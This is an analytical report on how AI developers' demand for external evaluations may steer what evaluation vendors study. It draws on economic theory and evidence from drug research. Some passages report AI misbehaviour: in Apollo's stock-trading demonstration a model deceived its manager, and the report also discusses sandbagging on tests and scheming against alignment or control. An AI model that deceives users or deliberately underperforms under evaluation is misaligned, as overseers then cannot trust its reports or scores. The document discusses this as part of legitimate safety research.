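# How AI developers' buying priorities shape what evaluation vendors study

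## AI evaluation vendors, their customers and the question of influence

An AI evaluation is a test or review of an AI system that helps people judge how dangerous the system might be. The companies that train the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work in-house. They also use outside organisations to check whether a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. An evaluation vendor is an outside organisation that a developer pays to do this work. "Evaluator" is a broader term that also includes organisations that assess models without payment.

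A handful of developers commission AI evaluations, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes doing this work employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. The developers also own the models, so nobody can test an unreleased one without their consent. If these few customers request the same kinds of test year after year, evaluators may become expert in those tests and little else. Some questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended, may then go unstudied because no developer has asked for work on them.

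### What an evaluation measures

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that "measures, characterizes, or analyzes" the properties of AI models or of the organisations running them. In practice, developers who share non-public information with outsiders mostly want either capability evaluations, which show what a model can do at its best, or propensity evaluations, which show what it tends to do when several actions are available.

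To test the biology capabilities of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI recruited a panel of subject-matter experts and gave them a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. This kept refusals from hiding what the model could do. The experts devised their own biological scenarios, worked through them from start to finish with the model, and scored how useful its guidance was. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the aim was to learn whether the model could bring a motivated novice materially closer to doing such work competently.

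Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI systems, built a well-known propensity test for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. In the test, a language model played a stock trader under pressure to improve its results and received an insider tip. It traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. Apollo Research (2024) said the demonstration showed that language models can "strategically deceive their primary users when put under pressure".

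In practice the two kinds of test overlap. A model that detects it is being tested may perform badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, so they must check whether it tends to do this before they can trust its capability score. For this reason OpenAI has let several outside groups read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Some evaluators review a developer's evidence instead of running tests themselves. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that generating facts and analysing evidence require such different skills that one organisation perhaps should not attempt both. Reviewers also depend more than testers on what the developer gives them. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss, it ran its own experiments on whether an attacker could retrain the model to be dangerous. It asked outsiders to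 criticise the method, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. That reason is sensible, but the arrangement meant that OpenAI, as the customer, decided what kind of work the outsiders did.

### Who the evaluators are

Commercial firms such as Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, sell testing as a service. Nonprofits usually specialise in one domain or method. METR, for example, measures how far models can work on their own, and SecureBio studies biological risk. Government institutes test models for the state. The best funded is the UK AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University groups such as Princeton's HAL do research on measurement, and academics mostly work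 with models that anyone can access.

Few outside groups see a model before release. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI who had tested o3 in advance, the company named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says outside evaluators can confirm a developer's own results, test its safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. The developer's control over what is studied varies among these uses. An expert brought in to fill a gap designs a test for the developer's internal use. An evaluator doing open-ended testing has a good deal of freedom because it picks its own methods, although OpenAI describes even this work as aimed at "a particular frontier capability". OpenAI says the outside team chooses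 the method but does not mention a choice of topic.

### Terms of engagement

The simplest arrangement is a paid contract. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, through direct payment or subsidised use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published also require a vendor to get written approval before publishing research, and treat anything the vendor creates or discovers with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information.

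Other evaluators, including METR, decline payment for their evaluations but accept access to models and the computing credits needed to run them. Developers can also give grants. OpenAI (2025) reported funding outside security researchers through its Cybersecurity Grant Program. A grant usually leaves the recipient freer than a contract does, but the funder still chooses the field, in this case cybersecurity.

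The newest arrangement places evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes embedded assessment as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced placements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the terms much narrower than employee-like access.

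### Access as payment

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still gets something of value from access to its models. Access to an unreleased model, or to a model's reasoning, lets a research group produce findings that its peers cannot, and those findings bring it publications, staff and donations. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators cannot take on every assessment and choose partly by what they stand to learn, for instance whether an engagement would let them pioneer a new type of access.

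AI developers decide which evaluators can access their models and how much access to give them. No general rule obliges developers to open a model to a particular evaluator, and an evaluator who wants to see the next model has reason to stay on good terms with its developer. Most outside testers can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. A test for hidden goals that relies on reading a model's internal activity also needs the weights, which are the numbers set by training. A study of how an unwanted behavior arose needs training records or earlier versions of the model. Evaluators cannot do these studies if the developer withholds the material they need.

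The timing of tests also limits what vendors can study. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests come too late for harms that arise while a company uses a model internally, and that they reveal little about the company's own monitoring and controls. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was seeking embedded placements at the time. The point about timing holds regardless, because a test of the finished model cannot observe what an earlier version did.

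*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how much a developer can decide about an assessment without paying the evaluator a fee. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. Transluce will examine selected internal tests of alignment and may ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce begins the pilot when the two organisations already plan a fuller assessment for early 2027, though its details are still open.

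Transluce, however, negotiated the right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It keeps editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, and can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will therefore be able to see some of OpenAI's influence on the work, if there is any. Access also gives developers influence only over organisations whose work requires it, and not every evaluator's does. Shlegeris says that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing those relationships would be a disappointment but "by no means an existential threat".

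### Steering the question and biasing the answer

The most common worry about paid evaluators is that they will give false reassurance. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, so the auditors had strong reasons to keep it happy. They examined the right accounts, and the harm came from vouching for them.

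A developer can influence an evaluation vendor's work by choosing what it studies, even without interfering in the results. Suppose a developer commissions ten tests of whether its model can help with cyberattacks and none of whether the model flatters users into bad decisions. All ten reports may be accurate, and the vendor may have been completely free to publish them. The public still learns nothing from them about flattery, and the vendor builds up its expertise in cyber testing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, raises this kind of concern when it warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people.

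The usual safeguards protect the honesty of an evaluator's findings but not its choice of what to study. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results removes one motive for a vendor to shade its findings, but it doesn't affect which findings anyone pays for. Conflict-of-interest rules have the same limit. The two problems sometimes overlap, for example when a developer refuses a request for access because it fears what the evaluator would find, or forbids publication of results on internal models, as OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does. But an evaluator can be honest in every report and still let its customers set its agenda, which is the kind of influence this section examines.

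### How demand could shape expertise

The argument that developers' priorities decide what evaluators know has four steps:

1. A developer asks outside evaluators for a particular kind of test.
2. A vendor that wants the work hires specialists and builds software, question sets and procedures for it.
3. With these in place, the vendor can do another job of the same kind more cheaply than a job of a different kind.
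4. The vendor's own research moves towards questions that suit its staff and tools.

Developers publicly tell evaluators what they want. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. Hiring specialists commits a vendor to their field because suitable people are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum describes the combination of deep AI knowledge with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity as rare, and a firm that has found a biologist with that combination will not readily move them to studying flattery by AI models.

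If a hypothetical cyber test suite takes eight months of staff time to build and one month to adapt to each new model, the vendor's first cyber job takes nine months and its second takes one. A job on an unfamiliar question would take nine again, so a customer who wanted it would have to pay far more or wait far longer, and most would settle for what the vendor already does well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a real project that also builds on earlier work, in this case joint research into scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a developer did not intend. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control.

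The last step is the least secure, because a vendor could use its income from routine tests to pay for research that no customer wants, in which case the same contracts would widen its agenda. Developers might also shape the field by picking evaluators who already share their concerns. Those organisations would grow while the others stayed small, and the field's research would come to match its customers' priorities even if no evaluator had changed its plans. A vendor's sincere statement that it chose its own subject therefore does not rule out customer influence on the field.

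### Other explanations

Researchers may simply study what they care about. Apollo Research already described itself as focused on "deceptively aligned AI systems" on its first anniversary in May 2024, and it made its trading demonstration for a government summit. Contracts cannot have created a speciality that came before them, though they may have sustained it.

Philanthropists can also influence what evaluators study. Evaluators generally rely on both donations and developers' payments, and a donor can favour a threat domain as easily as a customer can. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as one of its main priorities. Donors, evaluators and developers' safety staff from the same movement would tend to agree about what matters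 before any money changed hands. A match between what developers request and what evaluators study would then be poor evidence that the requests had any effect.

Developers may request evaluations because of the law, and a developer that orders a test to satisfy a regulator is passing on the regulator's priorities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

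Evaluators may also choose what to study based on what they know how to measure. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), earlier evaluations often treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. That format is cheap to run and easy to score. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, also give a clear result, although the Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to check whether they measure real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. There is no comparable score for whether a model slowly erodes its users' judgement over a year.

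Of these rival explanations, measurability is the hardest to separate from developer demand, because developers also prefer measurable questions. Their safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company tracks and the safeguards each level of risk requires, rely on thresholds, and developers need tests that can show when a model has crossed one. The most useful cases for separating the two explanations will therefore be easily measured questions that no developer asks about, and hard-to-measure questions that a developer has paid someone to find a way to measure.

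## Economic theory and evidence from medicine on how buyers direct research

Economists usually explain the direction of invention by who will pay for the results. AI evaluation is too new for anyone to have tested this explanation properly there, but medicine has decades of data. A simple calculation shows how it would apply to an evaluation vendor.

### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a vendor must spend $600,000 on specialists, software and a suite of tests to build expertise in a new threat domain, meaning a class of harm such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Each engagement, in which the vendor tests one model for one developer, then earns $150,000 after running costs. The vendor needs four engagements to recover its money, and it must complete them before the suite stops being useful. This can happen when new models answer every question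 correctly or when the questions leak into training data.

If four developers each release two models a year and want every release tested, the vendor sells eight engagements in a year. It earns $1.2 million, twice what it spent. If only one developer cares about the domain and asks for one test a year, a suite with a one-year life sells once and the vendor loses $450,000. In general the vendor breaks even when

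number of buyers × requests per buyer per year × life of the suite in years ≥ 4.

The vendor's profit or loss under different assumptions looks like this:

| Demand for the tests | Suite lasts six months | Suite lasts one year | Suite lasts two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, two requests a year each | $0 | +$600,000 | +$1,800,000 |
| Two developers, two requests a year each | −$300,000 | $0 | +$600,000 |
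| One developer, two requests a year | −$450,000 | −$300,000 | $0 |
| One developer, one request a year | −$450,000 at best | −$450,000 | −$300,000 |

Because vendors have so few customers, small changes in what those customers want have large effects. When the suite lasts a year, losing two of the four developers wipes out the vendor's entire profit. Questions that apply to every developer's models also have more possible customers. Any capable model might help somebody make a pathogen, so every developer might buy a test for that, while a study of how one company's training method shaped its own model has only that company as a possible customer.

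How long a test suite stays useful matters as much as how many developers buy it. If faster AI progress cuts that time from one year to six months, a domain that two developers could support will need four. Fast progress can therefore narrow the range of subjects that vendors can afford to study, even if developers keep ordering the same number of tests.

Vendors also have to estimate demand before they build anything, so a published list of priorities can change what they become good at before any developer signs a contract. Suppose a vendor could make eight sales a year in some domain but gives each only a 40% chance. It expects 3.2 sales and $480,000 in revenue, so it stays out. If developers then publicly name the domain as a priority, the vendor might raise its estimate to 75%. It would then expect six sales and $900,000, and would go ahead.

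A vendor needs less demand to maintain an established domain than to start a new one. If refreshing an old suite costs $200,000, two sales cover the cost. The vendor might then keep testing for a danger that interests one or two developers but decline to start on a newer danger that interests just as many.

A developer could pay the whole $600,000 itself, as companies do when they commission original research, so a question with one committed customer might still be studied. The questions most likely to go unstudied are those that a developer would like answered but would not fund alone, and those that matter mainly to people who are not customers.

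### Effort follows measurement and pay

Once a vendor has chosen its domains and hired its staff, it must decide how they spend their time. The standard economic treatment of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's model, paying for test scores can have the effect the critics expect.

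In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks for an employer. Let t stand for the amounts of attention the worker gives to each task, and C(t) for what the effort costs the worker. The employer gains B(t) but cannot observe t directly. It sees only noisy measurements, x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. It pays a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each measured result, so the wage is αᵀx + β. The worker's payoff in money terms is then

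αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

The last term is a deduction for risk, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the variance of the measurement errors, Σ. Only αᵀμ(t) and C(t) depend on how the worker spends the day, so the worker picks t to maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The employer's benefit, B(t), is not in that expression, so it affects the worker's choices only through what the employer decides to measure and reward.

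In the simplest case, the two tasks are equally tiring and measurements rise one for one with attention. The worker then maximises α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂). Since an hour is equally tiring on either task, the worker spends every hour on the task with the higher rate of pay. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero and the worker neglects it, however much the employer values it. In real jobs, people enjoy some tasks and tire of repetition, so the split is less extreme, but higher pay for one task still draws effort away from the other.

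Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should weaken the rewards for a measurable task when a hard-to-measure task needs the same worker's attention. Sometimes a flat wage is best even when some of the work can be measured well. They also concluded that an employer who can divide the work should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. In support, they cited research finding that electronics manufacturers tend to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents when part of the job is hard to measure.

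Evaluation vendors face a similar incentive. A developer can easily check that a vendor ran a cyber test on schedule and delivered a score, but it is much harder to check whether the vendor's researchers thought carefully about what the test misses. Since a vendor wins its next contract by finishing work the customer can see, this thinking is easier to neglect.

The problem may be even worse in AI evaluation than in the model. In the model, the employer suffers when workers neglect the unmeasured task, so it has a reason to weaken the incentives. A developer may lose nothing when a vendor neglects a question whose answer would mainly benefit the public. It would then have little reason to offer the flat, unrestricted funding that the model implies is best.

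### Undone science

Sociologists call research that goes missing in this way "undone science". Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in the paper of that name, used the term for research that social movements or other civil society groups think could benefit many people but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. David Hess, a co-author, had earlier studied how such gaps leave campaigners without the knowledge they need to challenge an industry or a government. Because research is expensive and elites set the priorities of both public and private funders, scientific knowledge tends to reflect the interests and assumptions of privileged groups.

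One of their cases is a dispute over chlorine in the Great Lakes region. Jeff Howard, another co-author, interviewed 27 people involved, including regulators, campaigners, academics and industrial chemists. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, argued that governments should presume chlorinated industrial chemicals dangerous as a class. The chemical industry and federal regulators insisted on assessing each substance separately. Critics replied that no research programme could ever assess all the chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, which numbered in the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands.

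Companies had spent decades developing chlorine chemistry, and far less research had gone into alternatives. One person at the commission who opposed the phase-out told Howard that society could live without chlorine but that people were "captives of our past".

Regulators assessed chemicals one substance at a time, and that choice determined which studies counted as useful without anyone having to forbid other research. Those studies could keep producing accurate results about individual chemicals without ever showing whether the class as a whole was safe. A system that tests one AI model at a time for one listed danger at a time could have a similar blind spot.

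Frickel and colleagues call the influence of elites "only a tendency". Funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, scientists keep some independence, and some projects need no outside money. The evidence is also limited because it comes mainly from interviews and observation, and three of the four case studies concern health or the environment. The researchers say they cannot tell how far the pattern extends to other sciences.

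Calling research "undone" also implies that it is worth doing. Other scientists may disagree with campaigners about that, and counting missing studies cannot settle the question. To show that money caused a gap, researchers need to compare subjects that differ in commercial reward but are otherwise alike. Economists who study the drug industry have found several ways to attempt this.

### Market size and new drugs

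Companies develop more drugs for conditions with large markets, but the causation might run the other way, because a good new drug enlarges its own market. In 2004 the economists Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this problem by using changes in the age of the American population, which had almost nothing to do with developments in the laboratory. As the baby boomers grew older, markets shrank for drugs that mostly young people take and grew for drugs that mostly middle-aged people take.

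Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. They used a survey of about 28,000 Americans a year from 1996 to 1998 to calculate what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They then applied those fixed shares to each age group's changing income from 1970 to 2000. This gave them a measure of each category's potential market that changed only with demographics and incomes. They compared this measure with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each five-year period.

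Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, which are a better sign of innovation, the increase was 4% to 6%. The number of these drugs depended most strongly on market size at the time of approval and five years later. Since research typically begins 10 to 15 years before approval, companies seem to have planned for customers one or two decades ahead.

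The numbers look implausibly large partly because Acemoglu and Linn measured potential markets rather than actual spending. Spending grew about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market, so the number of innovative drugs rose roughly in proportion to spending. Acemoglu and Linn also warned that the extra drugs might be less useful than the ones companies would have developed anyway.

Their theoretical model has a feature in common with the break-even example. It gives the rate of new drugs of one type as

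n = max{δ(λ − 1)γY − r, 0}.

Here Y is the total income of the people who need that type of drug, γ is the share of income they spend on it, λ is the factor by which each innovation improves quality, δ is the number of innovations a dollar of research yields, and r is the interest rate. When Y is small enough, the formula gives zero, so people with a rare disease or little money get no research unless δ is high enough to make up for the small market.

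Later researchers have disagreed about the size of the effect. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and estimated an elasticity of 0.23, meaning that a 1% larger expected market brings 0.23% more innovation. By that estimate, doubling a market would raise innovation by only about 17%. A study quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2017) estimated a much higher elasticity, about 2.8, for new approvals. It examined Medicare Part D, which extended public insurance for older Americans to outpatient prescriptions. The estimates use different measures of markets and innovation, so they are not strictly comparable, but they all suggest that larger markets bring more innovation.

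A government can also create the demand. Acemoglu and Linn describe work by Amy Finkelstein on three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government introduced funds to protect some vaccine makers from lawsuits, in 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare decided to pay for flu vaccination. Companies then ran significantly more trials of new vaccines against those diseases. A law that required every AI developer to test for a particular danger might affect evaluation vendors similarly, by increasing the number of buyers for those tests from one or two to every developer.

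None of these studies shows that research was misdirected. A large market often means that many people are ill, so companies that pursue it may be doing what patients need. Evidence of misdirection has to come from cases where the most profitable research differs from the research that would most benefit patients.

### Cancers that take too long to study

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found such a case in cancer. To get a cancer drug approved, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. A trial can show this quickly in very sick patients, but in patients with early-stage disease, researchers may have to wait many years for enough deaths to reveal a difference.

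Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show the contrast. A private company paid for one, which tested a treatment for cancer that had spread, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, and took three years overall. The US National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the other, which tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed patients for a median of 9.1 years, and took 18 years overall.

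Budish and colleagues matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. The Journalist's Resource gives the scale of the sample as 80 types of cancer in three main stages. The pattern was very strong:

| Stage of cancer | Number of clinical trials, 1973–2011 |
|---|---|
| Recurrent (returned after treatment, with very poor prospects) | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant parts of the body) | 11,923 |
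| Regional (spread nearby) | 10,404 |
| Localised (not spread) | 6,083 |
| Prevention | 523 |

About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer survive for five years, compared with about 70% of those with localised cancer. A rough adjustment for the years of life lost at each stage barely changed the pattern. But the counts alone do not show that waiting time is the cause, because there might be fewer promising research ideas for early cancers.

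To test this, the researchers turned to cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that stands in for survival. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that trials for leukaemia and lymphoma can use patients' white blood cell counts, so a trial for a slow-moving leukaemia need not take longer than a trial for a deadly one. Among these cancers, Budish and colleagues found no tendency for research to fall as survival times rose. According to IFP, an American policy think tank, blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours, and each year cut from the wait raised investment by between 7% and 23%.

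Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as how easily doctors can take samples, so comparing them isn't a perfect experiment. For further evidence, Budish and colleagues compared funders. Both public and private research fell as the wait grew longer, but private research fell significantly more. They also found that all six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

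*What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019) explains how the team estimated the loss. The gap in survival gains between blood cancers and other cancers was 1.07 years of life per patient. Across Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, that amounted to 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The estimate assumes that quicker trials would have improved survival as much for solid tumours as they did for blood cancers, which nobody can check. It gives an order of magnitude for a loss that can't be observed directly, because the missing drugs were never developed.

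The cancer study also bears on the rival explanation that evaluators study whatever they know how to measure. In cancer research, the available measures affected commercial demand. Companies avoided slow cancers because they could not get an answer soon enough to profit from it, and they invested when a faster measure became available. If evaluation works the same way, someone who invents a quick and valid test for a neglected danger could create demand for that test without first changing developers' priorities. Public funders also favoured quick trials, though less strongly, so replacing a commercial customer with a public one would probably reduce the neglect of slow questions without ending it.

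### Companies that sponsor research on their own products

An AI developer that commissions an evaluation is paying outsiders to study something it makes, which is more like a food company sponsoring nutrition research than a drug company developing a treatment in the hope of future sales. The University of Sydney (2018) describes a review of this kind of sponsorship by its researcher Alice Fabbri and colleagues. They searched three academic databases for studies, in any field, of how companies influence the choice of research topics, and found 36.

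Nineteen of the studies compared research topics across sponsors and showed that industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities that companies can sell. Fabbri told Research Career, in *Research risked by corporate distortion*, that medical companies favour drugs and devices. Food companies typically pay for research on single nutrients instead of whole diets, which helps them market manufactured products containing those nutrients. Seven studies drew on companies' internal documents, which described strategies for shifting entire fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

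In an earlier study, Fabbri and colleagues looked at the topics of research projects sponsored by the food industry. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of the projects examined lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, and 10% examined highly processed food. Exercise does affect obesity, and each project may have been honest and competent, but together they directed attention away from the sponsors' products.

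Comparisons of topics by sponsor don't establish that sponsors changed what scientists studied, because scientists who already liked studying single nutrients may have sought food industry money. The internal documents are better evidence of the sponsors' intent, but they come from particular companies and cannot show how common such strategies are.

Studies of universities also disagree. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some in which work with industry skewed academic agendas and others in which it made no significant difference. It also criticizes much of this research for relying on asking scientists whether money influenced them, since they may not notice influences on their own choice of subject. Interviews with AI evaluators would have the same flaw.

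Sponsors can also distort results, a problem researchers have studied in more depth. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* cites work on sugary drinks in which most industry-funded studies reported no effect on weight or diabetes, while nearly all independent studies found harm. The paper applies lessons from medicine to social media, an industry that, like AI, controls much of what outsiders need to study it. It warns that a sponsor's influence often begins with the choice of research agenda, before anyone collects data.

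### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Patents are one clear difference between drug companies and evaluation vendors. A company that patents a new drug gets 20 years of legal protection from copies, and a long trial uses up part of that time before the first sale. Budish and colleagues suggested that companies avoid slow cancers partly for this reason and partly out of corporate impatience, but they could not say how much each contributed. Evaluation vendors have no comparable period of protection, so some unknown share of the cancer result does not apply to them. However, rivals can use any unpatented method that a vendor publishes, which makes it riskier to spend years developing a test for a market that does not yet exist.

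The markets for drugs and AI evaluations differ even more in their number of buyers. Millions of patients and their insurers buy drugs, so demand changes gradually and companies can forecast it from the age of the population. Only a handful of AI developers buy evaluations, so one company's new safety policy can double the demand for a test or end it. The percentages from the drug studies therefore cannot be used to predict how much evaluators would respond, even if evaluators would respond in the same direction.

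Evaluation buyers also differ from drug buyers in how directly the harm affects them. People buy medicine because they are ill, so the market for a drug gives at least a rough signal of how much suffering the disease causes. Developers buy evaluations partly to avoid harm, but also to satisfy regulators and reassure customers, and many of the people an AI system might hurt have no part in the purchase. In this respect, the drug studies may understate the danger of misdirected research.

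However, many people join evaluators because they worry about AI, and some would study a neglected danger even at a loss. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if the worker and the employer want exactly the same thing, the best contract contains no incentive pay, because the worker will divide attention correctly without it. Staff who care more about the public than about the customer could likewise resist favouring paid work. But their organisation still has to cover its payroll, so their freedom to do this depends on a surplus from contracts or on other funding.

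That money often comes from philanthropists. In the break-even example, a grant of $450,000 would let the vendor build its suite for a single developer that asks for one test. Donations could therefore support the subjects that the market neglects. Drug research has charitable funders too, but for an evaluator whose staff costs a few million dollars a year, one large donor can matter more than all its customers together. Whether donations widen the range of subjects studied depends on what donors want. Frickel and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they will, arguing that elites set the priorities of several kinds of funder.

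### A simulation of an evaluator that sells to developers

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a computer simulation of the AI industry with six fictional developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of investor and 51 groups of consumers. Each developer has a separate ability level for reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. In each month of a 40-month run, the developers divide their budgets among capability research, safety and product work. The evaluator then scores their models on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and consumers and investors respond to the scores. The developers, regulator and investors follow fixed rules in some runs and are controlled by language models in others.

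The researchers used the simulation mainly to study secret test questions, but they also ran a smaller experiment on what they call evaluator capture. In this experiment, the evaluator is a company that sells services to the developers it ranks. In the runs where language models make the decisions, a developer can submit up to ten attempts each month, paying a fee for each extra one, and keep the best score. Because every score contains some random error, the best of many attempts tends to exceed the model's true ability. With ten attempts and normally distributed errors, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

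Developers who pay also get early access to new benchmarks. A paying developer's estimate of what a benchmark rewards moves 70% of the way towards the evaluator's scoring weights. All six developers can buy these services on the same terms, though some have larger budgets for them.

Dave and colleagues compared two pairs of runs in which language models made the decisions. The runs in each pair shared a random seed and differed only in whether the evaluator sold its services. When it did, the developer that gained was Apex AI, which starts with the highest safety ability of the six. Its market share was 6.9 percentage points higher in one pair and 9.3 points higher in the other, an average gain of 8.1 points. Yet it devoted 2.2 percentage points less of its budget to safety. Average safety across the industry fell by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between benchmark scores and actual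 consumer satisfaction widened slightly.

Dave and colleagues attribute Apex's gain to how well placed it was to use the extra attempts and early access, not to its safety record. Wealth alone doesn't explain the gain either, because three rivals had larger allowances to spend on submissions.

Two pairs of runs are very little evidence. When evaluations were sold, market concentration fell in the language-model runs but rose slightly in the 30 rule-based runs, and that rise was statistically uncertain. The researchers set the simulation to publish scores without delay, which gives inflated scores the greatest possible effect. The simulated evaluator runs public leaderboards, and the simulation leaves out the tests for dangerous capabilities that developers use when deciding whether to release a model. The researchers present their results as hypotheses for others to test.

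The experiment's larger limitation for the question of research agendas is that it models what payers gain, not which topics the evaluator studies. Payment affects a developer's scores and its advance knowledge of the tests, but the benchmarks arrive in a preset order. Dave and colleagues also sketch a version, which they have not run, where a developer helps fund a benchmark and learns its contents before competitors do, but this version also concerns the sponsor's advantage.

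The simulation has a separate mode in which the evaluator chooses new benchmarks from a pool of 22. Its rule-based evaluator picks the one that best covers consumer needs that existing tests neglect. If paying developers could influence that choice, researchers could use the simulation to study how customers affect what gets evaluated. When paying developers kept an ability out of the tests, developers might also work on it less, because the simulated developers give benchmarks a weight of 80% when they decide which abilities to improve.

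## What developers say they want tested

AI developers sometimes publish what they want outsiders to test, but some of these documents are firmer commitments than others. When a developer funds new evaluations or assigns a task to a named evaluator, someone will do the work. A safety framework commits the developer to testing for certain dangers but usually lets it do the testing itself.

### Anthropic's 2024 call for evaluations

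In July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outside organisations to build new evaluations and listed the kinds it wanted, starting with those related to its AI Safety Levels, the tiers in its safety framework that require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. It wanted tests for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for models' ability to act on their own, for other threats to national security, for social manipulation and for misalignment. Under misalignment, it described models that might learn dangerous goals, keep them through safety training and deceive people about them.

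The second group was broader and included advanced science, refusals of harmful requests, performance in many languages, and effects on society such as discrimination, over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment and economic change. The third group was tools and methods for evaluators, such as the uplift trial, a controlled experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

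Anthropic also said it preferred tests that run automatically and, other things being equal, tests with thousands of questions over tests with a hundred. That format suits questions about chemistry much better than a study of emotional attachment, though Anthropic listed both subjects.

### The risks in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks create steadier demand than calls for proposals, because the developer has to check new models against the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion and set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It put sandbagging and attempts to undermine safeguards in a lower tier of "research categories", without such thresholds.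 A vendor planning its hiring from the revised framework would have expected regular work on biology and cyberattack, and perhaps some on sabotage later.

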